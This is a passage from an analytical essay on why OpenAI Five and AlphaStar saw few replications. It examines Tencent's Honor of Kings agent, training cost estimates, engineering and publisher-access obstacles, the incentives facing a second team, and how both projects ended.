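where Q is the branch's average value so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached the point it starts from, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 0.1, and the search has tried one hero 100 times with an average of 0.55 and another 10 times with an average of 0.52. The scores are about 0.57 and 0.59, so the search tries the second hero next.

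Unlike a finished game of Go, a completed draft has no winner yet, so Tencent trained one network on 30 million self-play samples to predict a team's chance of winning from the ten chosen heroes. It then simulated 10 million drafts and used this network's predictions to train a second network, which estimates the value of an unfinished draft. Drafting by tree search won 86% of 1,000 test games against random picks and 68% of another 1,000 against always picking the available hero with the highest win rate. Neither method drafts as well as a professional team, but the second result shows that the search did more than pick generally strong heroes.

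### Matches against professionals and the public

An earlier version of Tencent's agent won all 30 of its games against professional teams. It played with a pool of 20 heroes, the closest match to OpenAI Five's pool of 17. A program that won 90% of such games would win 30 in a row only about 4% of the time, so the agent was probably well ahead of these teams.

The 40-hero version played professional teams every week from 13 February to 30 April 2020. It won 40 of 42 games (95.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 83.8% to 99.4%). Tencent encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies. The two losses don't show that the larger pool made the agent weaker, since a program that wins 95.2% of its games would win 30 in a row about 23% of the time.

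From 1 to 5 May, Tencent made the agent available in the public version of the game, but only to players at about the highest rank. They could play it repeatedly, and winners earned a title and in-game rewards. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 games, or 97.7%.

Such a large sample gives a very precise average, but the precision can be misleading. Tencent's confidence interval, 97.66% to 97.74%, assumes the games were independent, although the same people could play many of them. The average also doesn't show whether the 14,767 losses were spread across many players or came mostly from a few who had learned to beat the agent. In OpenAI's Arena, one team had almost a quarter of the human wins. Even if some players were regularly beating Tencent's agent by the fifth day, the overall win rate might hardly have changed.

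The agent was therefore superhuman in that it beat professional teams, in a game limited to 40 heroes. Ten weeks of matches gave professionals more opportunity to adapt than OG had in one afternoon, if the same teams came back. But a total of 40 wins doesn't show how results changed from week to week, which would be the best evidence of whether players were learning to exploit the agent.

Tencent's comparison with earlier programs is less reliable than its own results. Tencent credits the final AlphaStar with 11 games against professionals, but the first AlphaStar and its camera version played those games. It also counts eight games for OpenAI Five, whereas Berner and colleagues list 20. Tencent did test its agent in more games against professionals than OpenAI or DeepMind had, but the margin was smaller than its figures suggest.

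### How the two games compare

*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes Honor of Kings as less complex than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer abilities for each hero, fewer items that players have to activate, and usually shorter games. These differences make the game easier for a program to learn. Shorter games, for example, make it easier to connect an early decision with the final result.

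| | OpenAI Five | Tencent's 40-hero agent |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes available | 17 of 117 | 40 of 101 |
| Possible pairs of teams | 4.9 million | 214 billion |
| Input | About 16,000 numbers | 9,227 numbers, plus six small map images |
| Network | 159 million parameters | 17 million parameters |
| Response time | 217 milliseconds on average | 193 milliseconds |
| Drafting | Evaluation of all possible teams | Tree search |
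| Games against professionals | 12 of 12 won from October 2018 | 40 of 42 won |
| Public games | 7,257, open to everyone; 99.4% won | 642,047, top-ranked players only; 97.7% won |

Tencent's agent faced a greater variety of teams than OpenAI Five did, and its human opponents could use any item, whereas OpenAI had removed a few. The larger hero pool doesn't necessarily make Tencent's problem harder overall, because each hero in its game has fewer abilities to learn and the rest of the game is simpler.

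Both programs received data directly from the game. Tencent's agent averaged 80.5 actions per minute, almost the same as top players' 80.3, and spent slightly more of the game at very high speed (5% against 4%). Its advantage probably didn't come mainly from acting more often. But as with AlphaStar, an average doesn't show how much faster or more precise the program was in the fights that mattered. Human players of Honor of Kings also have to use touch controls on a phone, while the agent directly chose an action, a target and a direction.

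The public win rates aren't evidence that OpenAI Five was stronger. Tencent's opponents were much better on average, so one would expect even an equally strong program to win less often against them.

### A replication of the method or of the result

There is a strong case that Tencent replicated OpenAI's method. Working independently, its team used large-scale self-play and a version of PPO to beat professionals in another five-against-five game. Like OpenAI Five, the agent used an LSTM for memory and one set of parameters for all heroes, and its set of actions was similar. Tencent also tested its own version of OpenAI's original approach, which used random heroes throughout training. That version also converged with a pool of 20 heroes, although Tencent reported no matches against humans for it. These results are good evidence for Berner and colleagues' hypothesis that their method would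 carry over to other team games.

Tencent also did this quickly. Its 40-hero agent was beating professional teams by spring 2020, a year after OpenAI Five beat OG. So OpenAI's success in Dota 2 can't have depended on a secret that only OpenAI knew. Part of Tencent's success came from its own improvements, since it needed teacher models and a different drafting method to go beyond a small pool of heroes. But a replication doesn't have to copy every detail, and these changes solved a problem that OpenAI had run into and left unsolved.

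The case for counting Tencent's work as a replication of OpenAI's result is much weaker. Nobody can play the two agents against each other, and beating professionals in Honor of Kings doesn't establish that the same program or amount of training would be enough in Dota 2. Tencent's run took two weeks on 320 graphics processors and 35,000 CPUs, while OpenAI's Rerun took two months on different hardware. Some of the difference may come from Tencent's better training method and some from the easier game, but the published results don't separate the two effects. Tencent also published Honor of Kings itself and had practical uses for an agent that could play it.

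Tencent's work is best described as a transfer of OpenAI's method to another game. Its success makes it more likely that a well-funded team could match OpenAI Five in the 17-hero version of Dota 2, but it is weaker evidence about the full game. In October 2020, Tencent was still training an agent for all 101 Honor of Kings heroes. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* claims that its techniques apply to other MOBAs, but nobody is known to have tried them on Dota 2 at that scale.

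## Cost, engineering and access as obstacles to a second attempt

Most universities surely couldn't afford to build a rival to OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, but it is less obvious that large technology companies, the most likely rivals of OpenAI and DeepMind, couldn't. Cost is still a common explanation for the shortage of rivals. In November 2019, The Register wrote that teaching a computer to play StarCraft took "a ridiculous amount of resources". Wang and colleagues, who built SCC, called the computation a big obstacle for other researchers.

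### What one training run cost

Training OpenAI Five up to its match with OG took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or 6.7 × 10^22 operations. Rerun, which OpenAI later trained from scratch with OpenAI Five's final settings, took 150, or 1.3 × 10^22. Berner and colleagues counted only the GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel) that updated the network. Those GPUs accounted for about 30% of the cost. Another 30% went to GPUs that chose the actions in training games, 30% to the ordinary processors that ran Dota 2, and 10% to overheads such as evaluation. Multiplying the operation counts by a price per operation would therefore leave out most of the bill.

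Rerun used 512 GPUs to update the network, 512 to choose actions and 51,200 processors to run the game. Using those 1,024 GPUs for the 55 days from 18 May to 12 July 2019 comes to about 1.35 million GPU-hours.

OpenAI rented its machines from Google Cloud, which publishes its prices. eWeek's *Google's Preemptible GPUs Provide Extra Performance at a Huge Discount* reported in June 2018 that a P100, an Nvidia GPU, cost $1.46 an hour. A "preemptible" one, which Google could take back at any moment, cost $0.43. The faster V100 costs $2.48 an hour in a 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *GPU pricing*. The same list still has the P100 at $1.46, so the V100's price has probably not changed much either.

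Rerun's GPUs would have cost about $0.6 million with preemptible P100s, or $3.4 million with V100s at full price. If GPUs made up 60% of the bill, as they did for OpenAI Five, the whole run would have cost $1.0 million to $5.6 million. At the same cost per operation, OpenAI Five, which did 5.1 times as many operations, would have cost $5 million to $29 million.

AlphaStar ran on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents for 44 days, giving each agent 128 cores for choosing actions and 128 for learning. At eight cores per TPU, that is 32 TPUs per agent and about 405,000 TPU-hours in total. ITPro Today's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* (May 2019) gave a price of $32 an hour for 32 cores, or $8 per TPU. Google Cloud (2018) had already announced preemptible TPUs at 70% off, which would be $2.40. At these rates, AlphaStar's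 TPUs would have cost $1.0 million to $3.2 million.

AlphaStar also needed about 50,400 processor cores to run StarCraft II. The breakdown of OpenAI's spending implies a price of 0.4 to 2.5 cents per core-hour, which would add $0.2 million to $1.3 million to AlphaStar's cost. The same method can be used to estimate the cost of TStarBot-X, which Han and colleagues trained on 144 V100s and 13,440 cores for 57 days. Its lower estimate uses the price of preemptible V100s, which were also discounted by 70% (Kleban, 2018, *Introducing improved pricing for Preemptible GPUs*).

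| Training run | GPU- or TPU-hours | Processor-hours | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 1.35 million (GPU) | 68 million | $1.0–5.6 million |
| OpenAI Five, up to the OG match | about 6.9 million (GPU) | not estimated | $5–29 million |
| AlphaStar | 405,000 (TPU) | 53 million | $1.2–4.6 million |
| TStarBot-X | 197,000 (GPU) | 18 million | $0.2–0.9 million |

These are rough estimates, and the companies may have paid less. DeepMind belongs to Google, and Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that technology companies pay much less to use their own computers than their customers do, although Google also had to pay to develop its chips. A large technology company could afford even the highest figure in the table, and a well-funded start-up could afford most of the others.

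### Failed experiments and staff

The table covers single successful runs, but a second team would also have to pay for failed ones. Berner and colleagues warn that their figure for OpenAI Five leaves out small studies, false starts and everything before the last restart, and should be taken "with a large grain of salt".

In August 2018, OpenAI put its one-against-one program at 8 petaflop/s-days, the five-against-five program of June 2018 at 40, and the version that played on 5 August at 190. The August version was probably an early stage of the run for which Berner and colleagues give a total of 770, so adding all three figures to that total would be a mistake. The estimates may also count different things. OpenAI said that the final program had eight times as much training as the one that lost in August, and eight times 190 is about twice 770.

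At Tencent, Han and colleagues compared four versions of the TStarBot-X league, running each on all 144 GPUs for a week. The comparison took about 97,000 GPU-hours, almost half as many as the full 57-day run. They also decided when to switch on one of their main improvements without testing other dates, because repeating the full run would have been too expensive. A team with more money could have run that test and might have ended up with a stronger program.

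Staff may have cost more than the computers. OpenAI's paper credits 14 of its 25 authors with developing and training OpenAI Five. If each of the 14 cost $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, two years of work would come to $8.4 million. With computing and failed experiments included, a second OpenAI Five might have cost between $10 million and $40 million in 2020.

Later StarCraft teams appear to have needed fewer people. The AlphaStar paper has 42 authors, the SCC paper 12 and the TStarBot-X paper 11. Author counts are a poor measure of work, since AlphaStar's includes a professional player who advised the team, but the difference is large. The later teams could also build on what DeepMind had published.

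### How later teams spent less

Each SCC agent learned from about 1,000 games running in parallel, compared with 16,000 for an AlphaStar agent. SCC processed about 800 steps a second and AlphaStar about 50,000, roughly 60 times as many. SCC's longest-trained agent ran for 58 days, compared with 44 for AlphaStar, so AlphaStar processed about 47 times as many steps in total.

Some of the savings came from a smaller network. Wang and colleagues reduced the overview map from 128 by 128 squares to 64 by 64, which almost halved the data for each step with almost no effect on the results. They replaced a stack of 16 blocks in AlphaStar's network with a single layer. The part of the network that chose actions shared most of its parameters with the part that estimated the chance of winning. All the agents in the league also used the same group of machines to choose actions, with CPUs added when there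 weren't enough GPUs.

SCC weakens the claim that only a company like Google could afford this work, because inspir.ai used it to beat two professionals with far less throughput than AlphaStar. It is unclear how much money this saved, because Wang and colleagues say they used an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar but don't give the total number of machines.

SCC also had much less to learn, since it trained on one race's mirror match on one map. Four of AlphaStar's twelve agents played each race, so one race's share of the cost was about $0.4 million to $1.5 million. This is a fairer comparison for a one-race program, although AlphaStar's agents for each race still had to learn to play against all three.

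By that comparison, the whole AlphaStar run cost only about five times as much as TStarBot-X's at list prices, although AlphaStar's league processed about 30 times as many steps a second. Han and colleagues describe TStarBot-X as using "orders of less computation", but the difference in cost was smaller because Google's chips processed more steps per dollar. One TPU core cost $1 an hour and processed 390 steps a second, while a V100 cost $2.48 an hour and processed 210. A team that wanted all three races and several maps, on hardware like Tencent's, might therefore have to spend at least as much as DeepMind did.

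For Dota 2, a team could save money by training more slowly. Each update to OpenAI's network averaged over a large batch of game steps, and a batch one-eighth the size needs one-eighth as many machines. In OpenAI's tests, which covered only the early part of training, the network took just 2.5 times as long to learn with a batch one-eighth the size of Rerun's. Berner and colleagues estimated that the smaller batch would have lengthened Rerun from two months to five, and probably more.

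If five months were enough, the run would need 128 GPUs and cost $0.3 million to $1.7 million, or 31% (2.5/8) of Rerun's cost. But the advantage of a large batch seemed to grow as the program improved. If that advantage reached the full factor of eight, the slower run would take 16 months and save no money.

### Whether cost is still an obstacle

Cost is a much weaker explanation now than it was in 2019. Epoch AI, which tracks AI training, estimated in June 2025 that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 1,500 times as many as Rerun. Rerun's figure leaves out the GPUs that chose actions, but even if they doubled the total, GPT-4 would still have taken over 700 times as many operations.

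Spending has grown quickly too. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* looked at 45 models that were among the ten largest of their time and found that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a project that cost as much as a leading model in 2019 would cost about one-eightieth as much as a leading model in 2024.

One reply is that companies built their new computers for language models, so they are poorly suited to Dota. Game engines run on CPUs, and if CPUs have become cheaper more slowly than GPUs, the cost of a second OpenAI Five will also have fallen more slowly than GPU prices.

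There is some evidence for this. Rerun had 50 processors per GPU and TStarBot-X had 93 cores per GPU, while a standard one-GPU machine that Google Cloud offered in 2026 comes with only 12. Tencent also seems to have been short of games rather than learning capacity. Each of its training GPUs could process 210 steps a second but received only 43 new ones, so the system used every step about five times.

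OpenAI's division of costs makes it possible to work out how much this matters. Suppose GPU work becomes g times cheaper and processor work c times cheaper, while the overheads stay the same. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

0.6/g + 0.3/c + 0.1

If GPUs become ten times cheaper and CPU prices don't change, the bill falls to 46% of the original. Even if GPUs were free, 40% would remain. If GPUs become ten times cheaper and CPUs become twice as cheap, the bill falls to 31%.

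Processors may plausibly have improved more slowly, but the list prices here don't show whether they have. The P100 cost the same in 2018 and 2026 because cloud customers benefit by moving to newer chips, not by paying less for old ones. The reply mainly explains why repeating OpenAI's work hasn't become almost free. Even if nothing had become cheaper, a run like Rerun would cost at most about $6 million.

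### What the papers left out

Neither laboratory published a working system, so even a well-funded team would have to rebuild one. DeepMind released its network design, its settings and pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm rather than a program that runs). OpenAI described its system in detail but had trained OpenAI Five on Rapid, its own software platform. Small mistakes in rebuilding either system could be very expensive.

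OpenAI's own difficulties with out-of-date games are a good example. The system worked as a loop:

1. Processors ran games at about half normal speed, which let them run slightly more than twice as many at once.
2. A pool of GPUs chose the heroes' actions for about 60 requests at a time.
3. The processors sent off the results after every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, without waiting for the game to finish.
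4. Another pool of GPUs used these results to update the network, and released a new version after every 32 updates, roughly once a minute.

Early in the project, the processors sent only complete games, which could be several hours old by the time they arrived. Updates based on them were often useless or harmful. OpenAI later found that data only about eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the program from ever playing competently.

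A team that didn't know this could spend millions of dollars on a training run that never worked. Tencent's fivefold reuse of data might have handicapped TStarBot-X, although its different learning algorithm corrected for some of the problem.

Tencent also had to work out details of imitation learning that DeepMind had barely discussed. In recorded StarCraft games, some actions are extremely common and others are rare but important. When Han and colleagues trained a network on the unmodified recordings, it beat the game's elite bot 68% of the time. Giving common actions less weight and rare ones more raised the win rate to 85%. They also had to relabel many actions, because the same recorded command can mean "attack" for one unit and "set a meeting point" for a building.

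Engineering was therefore an obstacle, but in StarCraft it didn't last. Inspir.ai worked out many of the details before DeepMind published them. Tencent then released TStarBot-X's code and trained networks, and SenseTime did the same for DI-star. A new team can now start from a working program in StarCraft but would still have to build most of its own in Dota 2.

### Patches and permission

Both games keep changing. During its ten months of training, OpenAI Five switched to major new versions of Dota 2 in August, December and April, about four months apart. OpenAI adapted the existing network each time, but a later team might not have to. Rerun, OpenAI's training run from scratch, took two months, so a team with a finished system could retrain on a new version and play professionals before the next major update. It would still have to deal with smaller updates.

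Blizzard changed StarCraft II's set of competitive maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's final test. DeepMind didn't retrain the program and played only on the four of the seven maps it had already trained on. Updates can also make recordings of human games harder to use. Han and colleagues had to leave out one version of StarCraft II because its recordings produced errors when loaded.

A team can avoid all of this by training and testing on an old version of the game, as SenseTime does with DI-star. But human opponents then have to play a version they no longer practise on, which makes a win less convincing.

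The publishers' help is harder to replace. Blizzard gave everyone the tools to connect a program to StarCraft II, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar on anonymised games that Blizzard had released. Inspir.ai and Tencent used the same tools and also trained on public recordings. Blizzard did more for DeepMind in testing. Its staff helped set the match conditions, and it let AlphaStar play under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the official online service.

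Neither SCC nor TStarBot-X had access to Battle.net. Han and colleagues explain that they couldn't place their program in an official league without Blizzard's permission. Both teams had to invite players instead, so they tested against far fewer people, who knew they were facing a program. Without Blizzard's help, another team could build a program as strong as AlphaStar and still be unable to prove it in the same way.

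Lack of access can't be the only reason AlphaStar hasn't been fully replicated. A team without access could still train a program to play all three races through a camera view, then invite professionals to play against it, as Tencent did with ROA-Star for one race. No team is known to have done this for all three.

Berner and colleagues thank Valve for supporting their Dota 2 project, but they don't say how much the project depended on that support. Valve's public tools let anyone write bots, and *DotaClient*'s developers trained agents by self-play without OpenAI's resources. A company that wanted to run tens of thousands of games at once, or to open its agent to the public, might well have wanted Valve's agreement first. There is no sign that Valve refused any such request.

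Tencent had none of these problems with Honor of Kings, because it publishes the game. It could train on any version and open its agent to the public without asking permission, which must have helped. But a company that owns a game also has more use for a program that plays it well, so Tencent's success doesn't show how much access mattered.

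## Little reward for a second team, and the end of both projects

Several companies could have afforded to try to match OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, so cost and engineering don't fully explain why so few did. They may have had too little to gain. The first team to beat champions at a famous game gets publicity, a prestigious paper and applications from good researchers. A second team does much the same work for much less attention, and few customers would buy a program that plays a video game at professional level.

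Some teams did carry on, however. OpenAI and DeepMind also stopped soon after their successes, which could have either discouraged rivals or helped them.

### What a second team could expect

Suppose a company attempts a game agent only if

pR + L > C

where C is the cost, p is the chance of success, R is what success is worth to the company, and L is the value of what it learns whether or not it succeeds. In 2017 nobody knew whether ordinary reinforcement learning could cope with Dota 2, so L was large. Once OpenAI had published the answer, another team would learn much less by confirming it. R fell too, because someone else had already had the headlines.

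But publication also helps a second team, by raising p and lowering C. In a made-up example, an attempt that costs $10 million, has a 50% chance of success and teaches the company lessons worth $5 million pays off if success is worth more than $10 million. For a second team, the lessons might be worth only $1 million, but the first team's paper might cut the cost to $6 million and raise the chance of success to 80%. The attempt would then pay off if success were worth more than $6.25 million. The incentive argument therefore holds only if the reward falls faster than the cost.

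Some evidence suggests that being first mattered to both laboratories. BBC News' *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2* noted that publication in *Nature* let DeepMind claim a new milestone. OpenAI ended its announcement of the win over OG by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Greg Brockman later said that DeepMind had been working on a different game but "had nothing" yet, and that this contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release its technology. The source is The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2*, a short item in its coverage of the fight between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over OpenAI. If the report is accurate, OpenAI thought its lead was worth protecting, and withholding the technology made a second attempt more expensive for others.

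A second team would also get less scientific credit. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) said that critics often accused OpenAI of solving problems by adding more computing power. The journalist who wrote Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* consulted Mike Cook, an AI expert, and both thought that much of AlphaStar's significance depended on how far its success came from ingenuity rather than money. A team that spent the same money to get the same result would face this criticism without having done anything new.

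In the same article, DeepMind's David Silver said that an academic institution could probably match AlphaStar if it used its resources effectively, and that the total cost would not be "a shocking number". If he was right, the lack of university teams would be strong evidence that the rewards were low. But he had a reason to play down the cost, because DeepMind was trying to show that its result didn't come just from spending money. At list prices, AlphaStar's final training run alone would have cost more than a million dollars, which is a lot for a university.

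The incentives also affect which attempts become public. Irpan expected every professional Dota team to try to beat OpenAI Five in the Arena, because a team that won consistently would get free publicity and one that failed could keep quiet. Similarly, a company that tried to build a second OpenAI Five and reached only amateur level would have little reason to say so. There may have been more attempts than were published, though probably not many at full scale.

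As for buyers, people clearly enjoyed playing with these programs. Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 players from 225 countries for taking part in the Arena, where people could play alongside OpenAI Five's heroes as well as against them. The program needed no extra training for this cooperative mode, and testers told OpenAI they felt supported by it and learned from it. But playing was free, and the Arena lasted only four days, which Irpan attributed to the cost of running the program. Only Valve could have made it a permanent part of Dota 2. Most players don't need an opponent that can beat world champions, since a much weaker and cheaper one would beat them too.

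Strong players have more use for such a program, because it might discover strategies that people have missed. The 17-hero limit disappointed Irpan for this reason. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then Britain's top StarCraft II player, told BBC News that AlphaStar had needed more time to create its own innovations, and that it would be a bit disappointing if the project ended. But once a program's games are public, anyone can copy its ideas for free, so a company would struggle to earn much from them.

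### What the later teams gained

Tencent had the clearest use for its Honor of Kings agent because it publishes the game. In May 2020, it offered the agent to top-ranked players as a special event. A publisher can also use a strong agent to check whether a new hero is too powerful, or to replace a player who loses their connection. It is unclear how much any of this was worth to Tencent, but OpenAI would have needed Valve's cooperation to do the same in Dota 2.

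Blizzard owns StarCraft II, so Tencent must have had a reason other than ownership for its two StarCraft programs. It may have hoped to use the methods in its own games, or its researchers may just have found the problem interesting.

SenseTime seems to have used DI-star largely to advertise its other products. In its press release on DI-star, the company credited its SenseCore computing platform for the program's fast training and mentioned its products for game companies, which included AI-controlled players and tools for creating game content and art. Liu Yu, who ran the company's games division, said SenseTime would work with industry partners on further uses of AI. The company gave away DI-star and OpenDILab, its platform for decision-making AI, to encourage game companies to adopt the technology. SenseTime named no customers and gave no sales figures, so it is unclear whether the project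 paid for itself.

A game company would probably find inspir.ai's range of SCC agents, with their different strengths and styles, more useful than a single opponent that nobody can beat, but it is unknown whether SCC brought inspir.ai any business.

These teams also found ways to be first at something. SenseTime called DI-star the most powerful open-source model for StarCraft II. Tencent's StarCraft researchers trained a league with less computation, and later ran a longer test against professionals. Tencent's Honor of Kings system handled more than twice as many heroes as OpenAI Five. So a second team gets little for an exact repetition, but it can still publish a good paper if it changes the question.

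This may also be why all the StarCraft replications are narrow. A team that wants to show that its league trains better agents with less computation can do so with one race on one map. Adding the other two races would cost a lot more and wouldn't make the paper much more interesting.

### How OpenAI's project ended

On 15 April 2019, two days after the win over OG, OpenAI wrote that it was retiring OpenAI Five as a competitor, but added, "This isn't the end of our Dota work". It considered Dota more interesting and difficult than the standard research environments, and by then well understood. It planned to study how a program could learn to play competently from less data, and how people and AI could cooperate. Training stopped on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed.

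OpenAI then trained Rerun and published its paper that December, but it doesn't seem to have shown a stronger Dota agent since. It left at least one clear problem unsolved, because its attempt to expand the pool to 25 heroes had progressed too slowly. OpenAI suggested three possible reasons: the network was too small, the larger pool needed better matching of opponents, or new heroes needed more time to catch up with old ones. It thought these problems were solvable and could be interesting to solve in their own right. Irpan had guessed the day before that OpenAI wouldn't expand the pool, because it had no more public events planned and the work would take much more computation.

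The training system outlived the Dota program. OpenAI had already used the system, Rapid, to train a robot hand to turn a block. In October 2019, OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019) announced that the hand could now manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using the same reinforcement learning code as OpenAI Five. The hand learned entirely in simulation, with a new technique called automatic domain randomization:

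1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, with a fixed cube size, friction and so on.
2. Once the network performs well enough, the system widens the range of possible values, so the cube may now be slightly larger or the fingers more slippery.
3. The network learns to cope with this variety, and the system widens the ranges again.

The real world may then be just one more variation. A standard algorithm worked out which rotations would solve the cube, and the network had to carry them out. It succeeded 60% of the time on cubes that needed 15 rotations, but only 20% of the time on those that needed 26, the hardest case.

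OpenAI transferred its training code to the robot hand, but nothing that OpenAI Five had learned about Dota. OpenAI had been working on the hand since May 2017, so it was a parallel project that shared tools with the Dota project, not a successor to it.

The same is partly true of language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019, two months before it retired OpenAI Five, so it was already working on language models before it finished with games.

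Jakub Pachocki, who worked on OpenAI Five and is now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that around 2017 several OpenAI projects kept improving as the company gave them more computation. OpenAI then sought far more computing power than it had planned and increasingly concentrated on a few directions that could use it. He lists self-play, robotics and language modelling among the early projects, and calls language modelling the most notable "in retrospect".

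Other recollections fit this. Buteau, who collects Pachocki's public remarks, quotes an unofficial transcript of a 2025 podcast in which Pachocki said the Dota team had expected to hit a barrier and have to rethink its approach. Instead it spent two years scaling up. According to The Verge, Brockman recalled that Pachocki trained the first Dota bot on 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the cores and the program became twice as good. This must be a simplification, because 13 weeks of doubling would take 16 cores past the 128,000 OpenAI was using by the summer of 2018.

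The turn to language models probably explains why OpenAI did little more with Dota, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Pachocki's account shows why OpenAI would stop spending on Dota once language models looked more promising. But he doesn't say that it stopped for this reason, and he is writing seven years later, after language models made the company successful. In April 2019 OpenAI still expected to continue with Dota.

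### How DeepMind's project ended

DeepMind stopped at a lower level of play than OpenAI had. It told BBC News that about 50 to 100 people on Battle.net could still outperform AlphaStar. Silver said the lab "may rest at this point" instead of trying to match the very best players. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete, although AlphaStar, unlike earlier programs in chess and Go, had not beaten the world's best player.

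Some people disagreed that this was a good place to stop. Dave Churchill, a researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar the strongest program so far for any StarCraft game, but told Scientific American that StarCraft was "nowhere near being 'solved'". He thought AlphaStar was not close to world-champion level and was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, a leading British professional, gave BBC News the example of a game he watched in which the opponent built only aircraft, and AlphaStar failed to adapt and lost. By contrast, Jon Dodge of Oregon State University was surprised that AI had become "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft so soon.

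AlphaStar's record better supports Churchill's criticism, but it doesn't show that DeepMind stopped because it could no longer improve AlphaStar. After 27 days of training, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players on the European server, and after 44 days it was in the top 0.15%. Among 90,000 players, that is a rise from roughly 450th place to 135th in 17 days. Progress might have slowed soon afterwards, since each further step meant overtaking much better players, but there was no obvious sign of a limit.

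DeepMind said less than OpenAI about what would come next. It expected that its methods could apply to many other domains and hoped they would help with research on real-world problems. Its examples were robots, self-driving cars and virtual assistants, according to BBC News. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, told BBC News that such techniques depend on huge amounts of data in very stable situations, and that he didn't see AlphaStar as progress towards using them elsewhere. OpenAI, by contrast, could cite a working robot hand. The clearest later use of AlphaStar's methods was in the StarCraft programs of inspir.ai, Tencent and SenseTime.

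### A fixed target and an ageing record

A rival trying to catch up with an active project has to match a program that keeps getting stronger. A team that had matched OpenAI Five in April 2019, for example, would have been far behind Rerun by July. Once OpenAI stopped improving its program, catching up should have become easier.

Ending the projects also made it harder for a rival to prove it had caught up. A new chess engine can play thousands of games against the best existing ones, and the result is clear to everyone. A new Dota agent can't play OpenAI Five, because OpenAI retired it without releasing it. DeepMind published recordings of AlphaStar's ladder games but no agent to play against. A rival therefore has to test its agent against human professionals and compare the results with games from 2019, as Tencent did. Even if its agent were better, people could always argue about the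 opponents and the rules.

Ending the projects also affected the leaders' own programs. OpenAI Five's win over OG still stands, but the same network might not beat the champions of 2026, because it never trained on later versions of Dota 2. Even a single update could cause problems. OpenAI had been training the program with 18 heroes, for example, but dropped Lich because Valve had changed his abilities so much. The network also can't learn from its defeats, whereas people can keep studying its recorded games.

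A long-standing record is therefore weak evidence of a lasting lead in ability. Rivals or human players might have overtaken a frozen program without anyone noticing. Even if OpenAI had kept OpenAI Five online, professionals had little reason to spend months learning to beat it, because tournaments pay them to practise the full game, not a version with 17 heroes. Players who beat it in their spare time during the Arena might have gained some publicity, but preparing for it as seriously as for a world championship would not have paid. Low rewards may therefore have limited challenges to OpenAI Five from people as well as from other programs.

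### Did the endings keep rivals away?

The end of the two projects does not seem to explain the lack of rivals. If it did, other teams would probably have been at work while OpenAI and DeepMind were active, and would have given up once they stopped. In StarCraft II, Inspir.ai began with DeepMind's announcement of January 2019 and continued after DeepMind stopped. Tencent and SenseTime published their StarCraft programs even later, and ROA-Star appeared four years after AlphaStar's last public games. In Dota 2, no team is known to have come close to OpenAI and then given up.

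It seems more likely that the projects ended, and lacked rivals, because researchers had learned most of what they wanted to know. OpenAI had wanted Dota to force it to invent better methods, but increasing the scale was enough. In April 2019 it wrote that it had built a world-class program "without hitting any fundamental performance limits". Once this was public, other companies no longer had to spend millions to find out whether reinforcement learning could master such a game.

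The later teams' choice of problems supports this. Tencent and inspir.ai worked on questions that OpenAI and DeepMind had left open: how to use less computation, how to keep a small league varied, how to make a program harder to exploit and how to handle more heroes. They didn't try to settle again whether the methods worked.

There are two reasons for caution. First, companies prefer to describe a stopping point as a success, and DeepMind's claim to have completed the challenge is easier to doubt because dozens of people could still beat AlphaStar. Second, some interesting questions about Dota 2 remained open. Nobody had shown why OpenAI's program struggled with 25 heroes, or whether any program could play with all 117. If curiosity were all that mattered, someone should have tried to find out. Researchers may have wanted the answers, but not enough to pay for them when they could study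 similar problems more cheaply elsewhere.

### Comparing the explanations across three games

Cost, low reward and the endings would each lead one to expect somewhat different things in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Honor of Kings.

| Main reason for few rivals | StarCraft II | Dota 2 | Honor of Kings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | More teams, and fuller replications, as computing gets cheaper. Wrong so far: the known programs are all narrow | A second team once costs fall. Wrong so far | Success by a rich company. Right |
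| Low reward | No exact repetition, and few attempts of any kind. Right about repetition, but three companies built programs | No serious attempt. Right so far | Investment mainly by the publisher. Right |
| The endings | Fewer attempts after October 2019. Wrong: all four later programs appeared after that | Fewer attempts after April 2019. Hard to test, since no strong rival is known from before | Less interest from Tencent once OpenAI stops. Wrong |

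The endings do worst. Tencent's 40-hero agent played its matches a year after OpenAI retired OpenAI Five, and StarCraft teams kept appearing for years.

Cost is a better explanation for the first few years. It helps explain why universities stayed away and why the StarCraft teams reduced the problem to a single race. But if cost were the main obstacle, there should be more attempts now that computation is cheaper, and there is no sign of this in either StarCraft II or Dota 2.

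The low-reward explanation fits all three games fairly well, but it is also the easiest to stretch, because whenever a company builds an agent, one can say afterwards that it must have had something to gain. The explanation is informative only when the reward is visible beforehand, as it was for Tencent in Honor of Kings. That Tencent would also build two programs for another company's game would have been much harder to predict.

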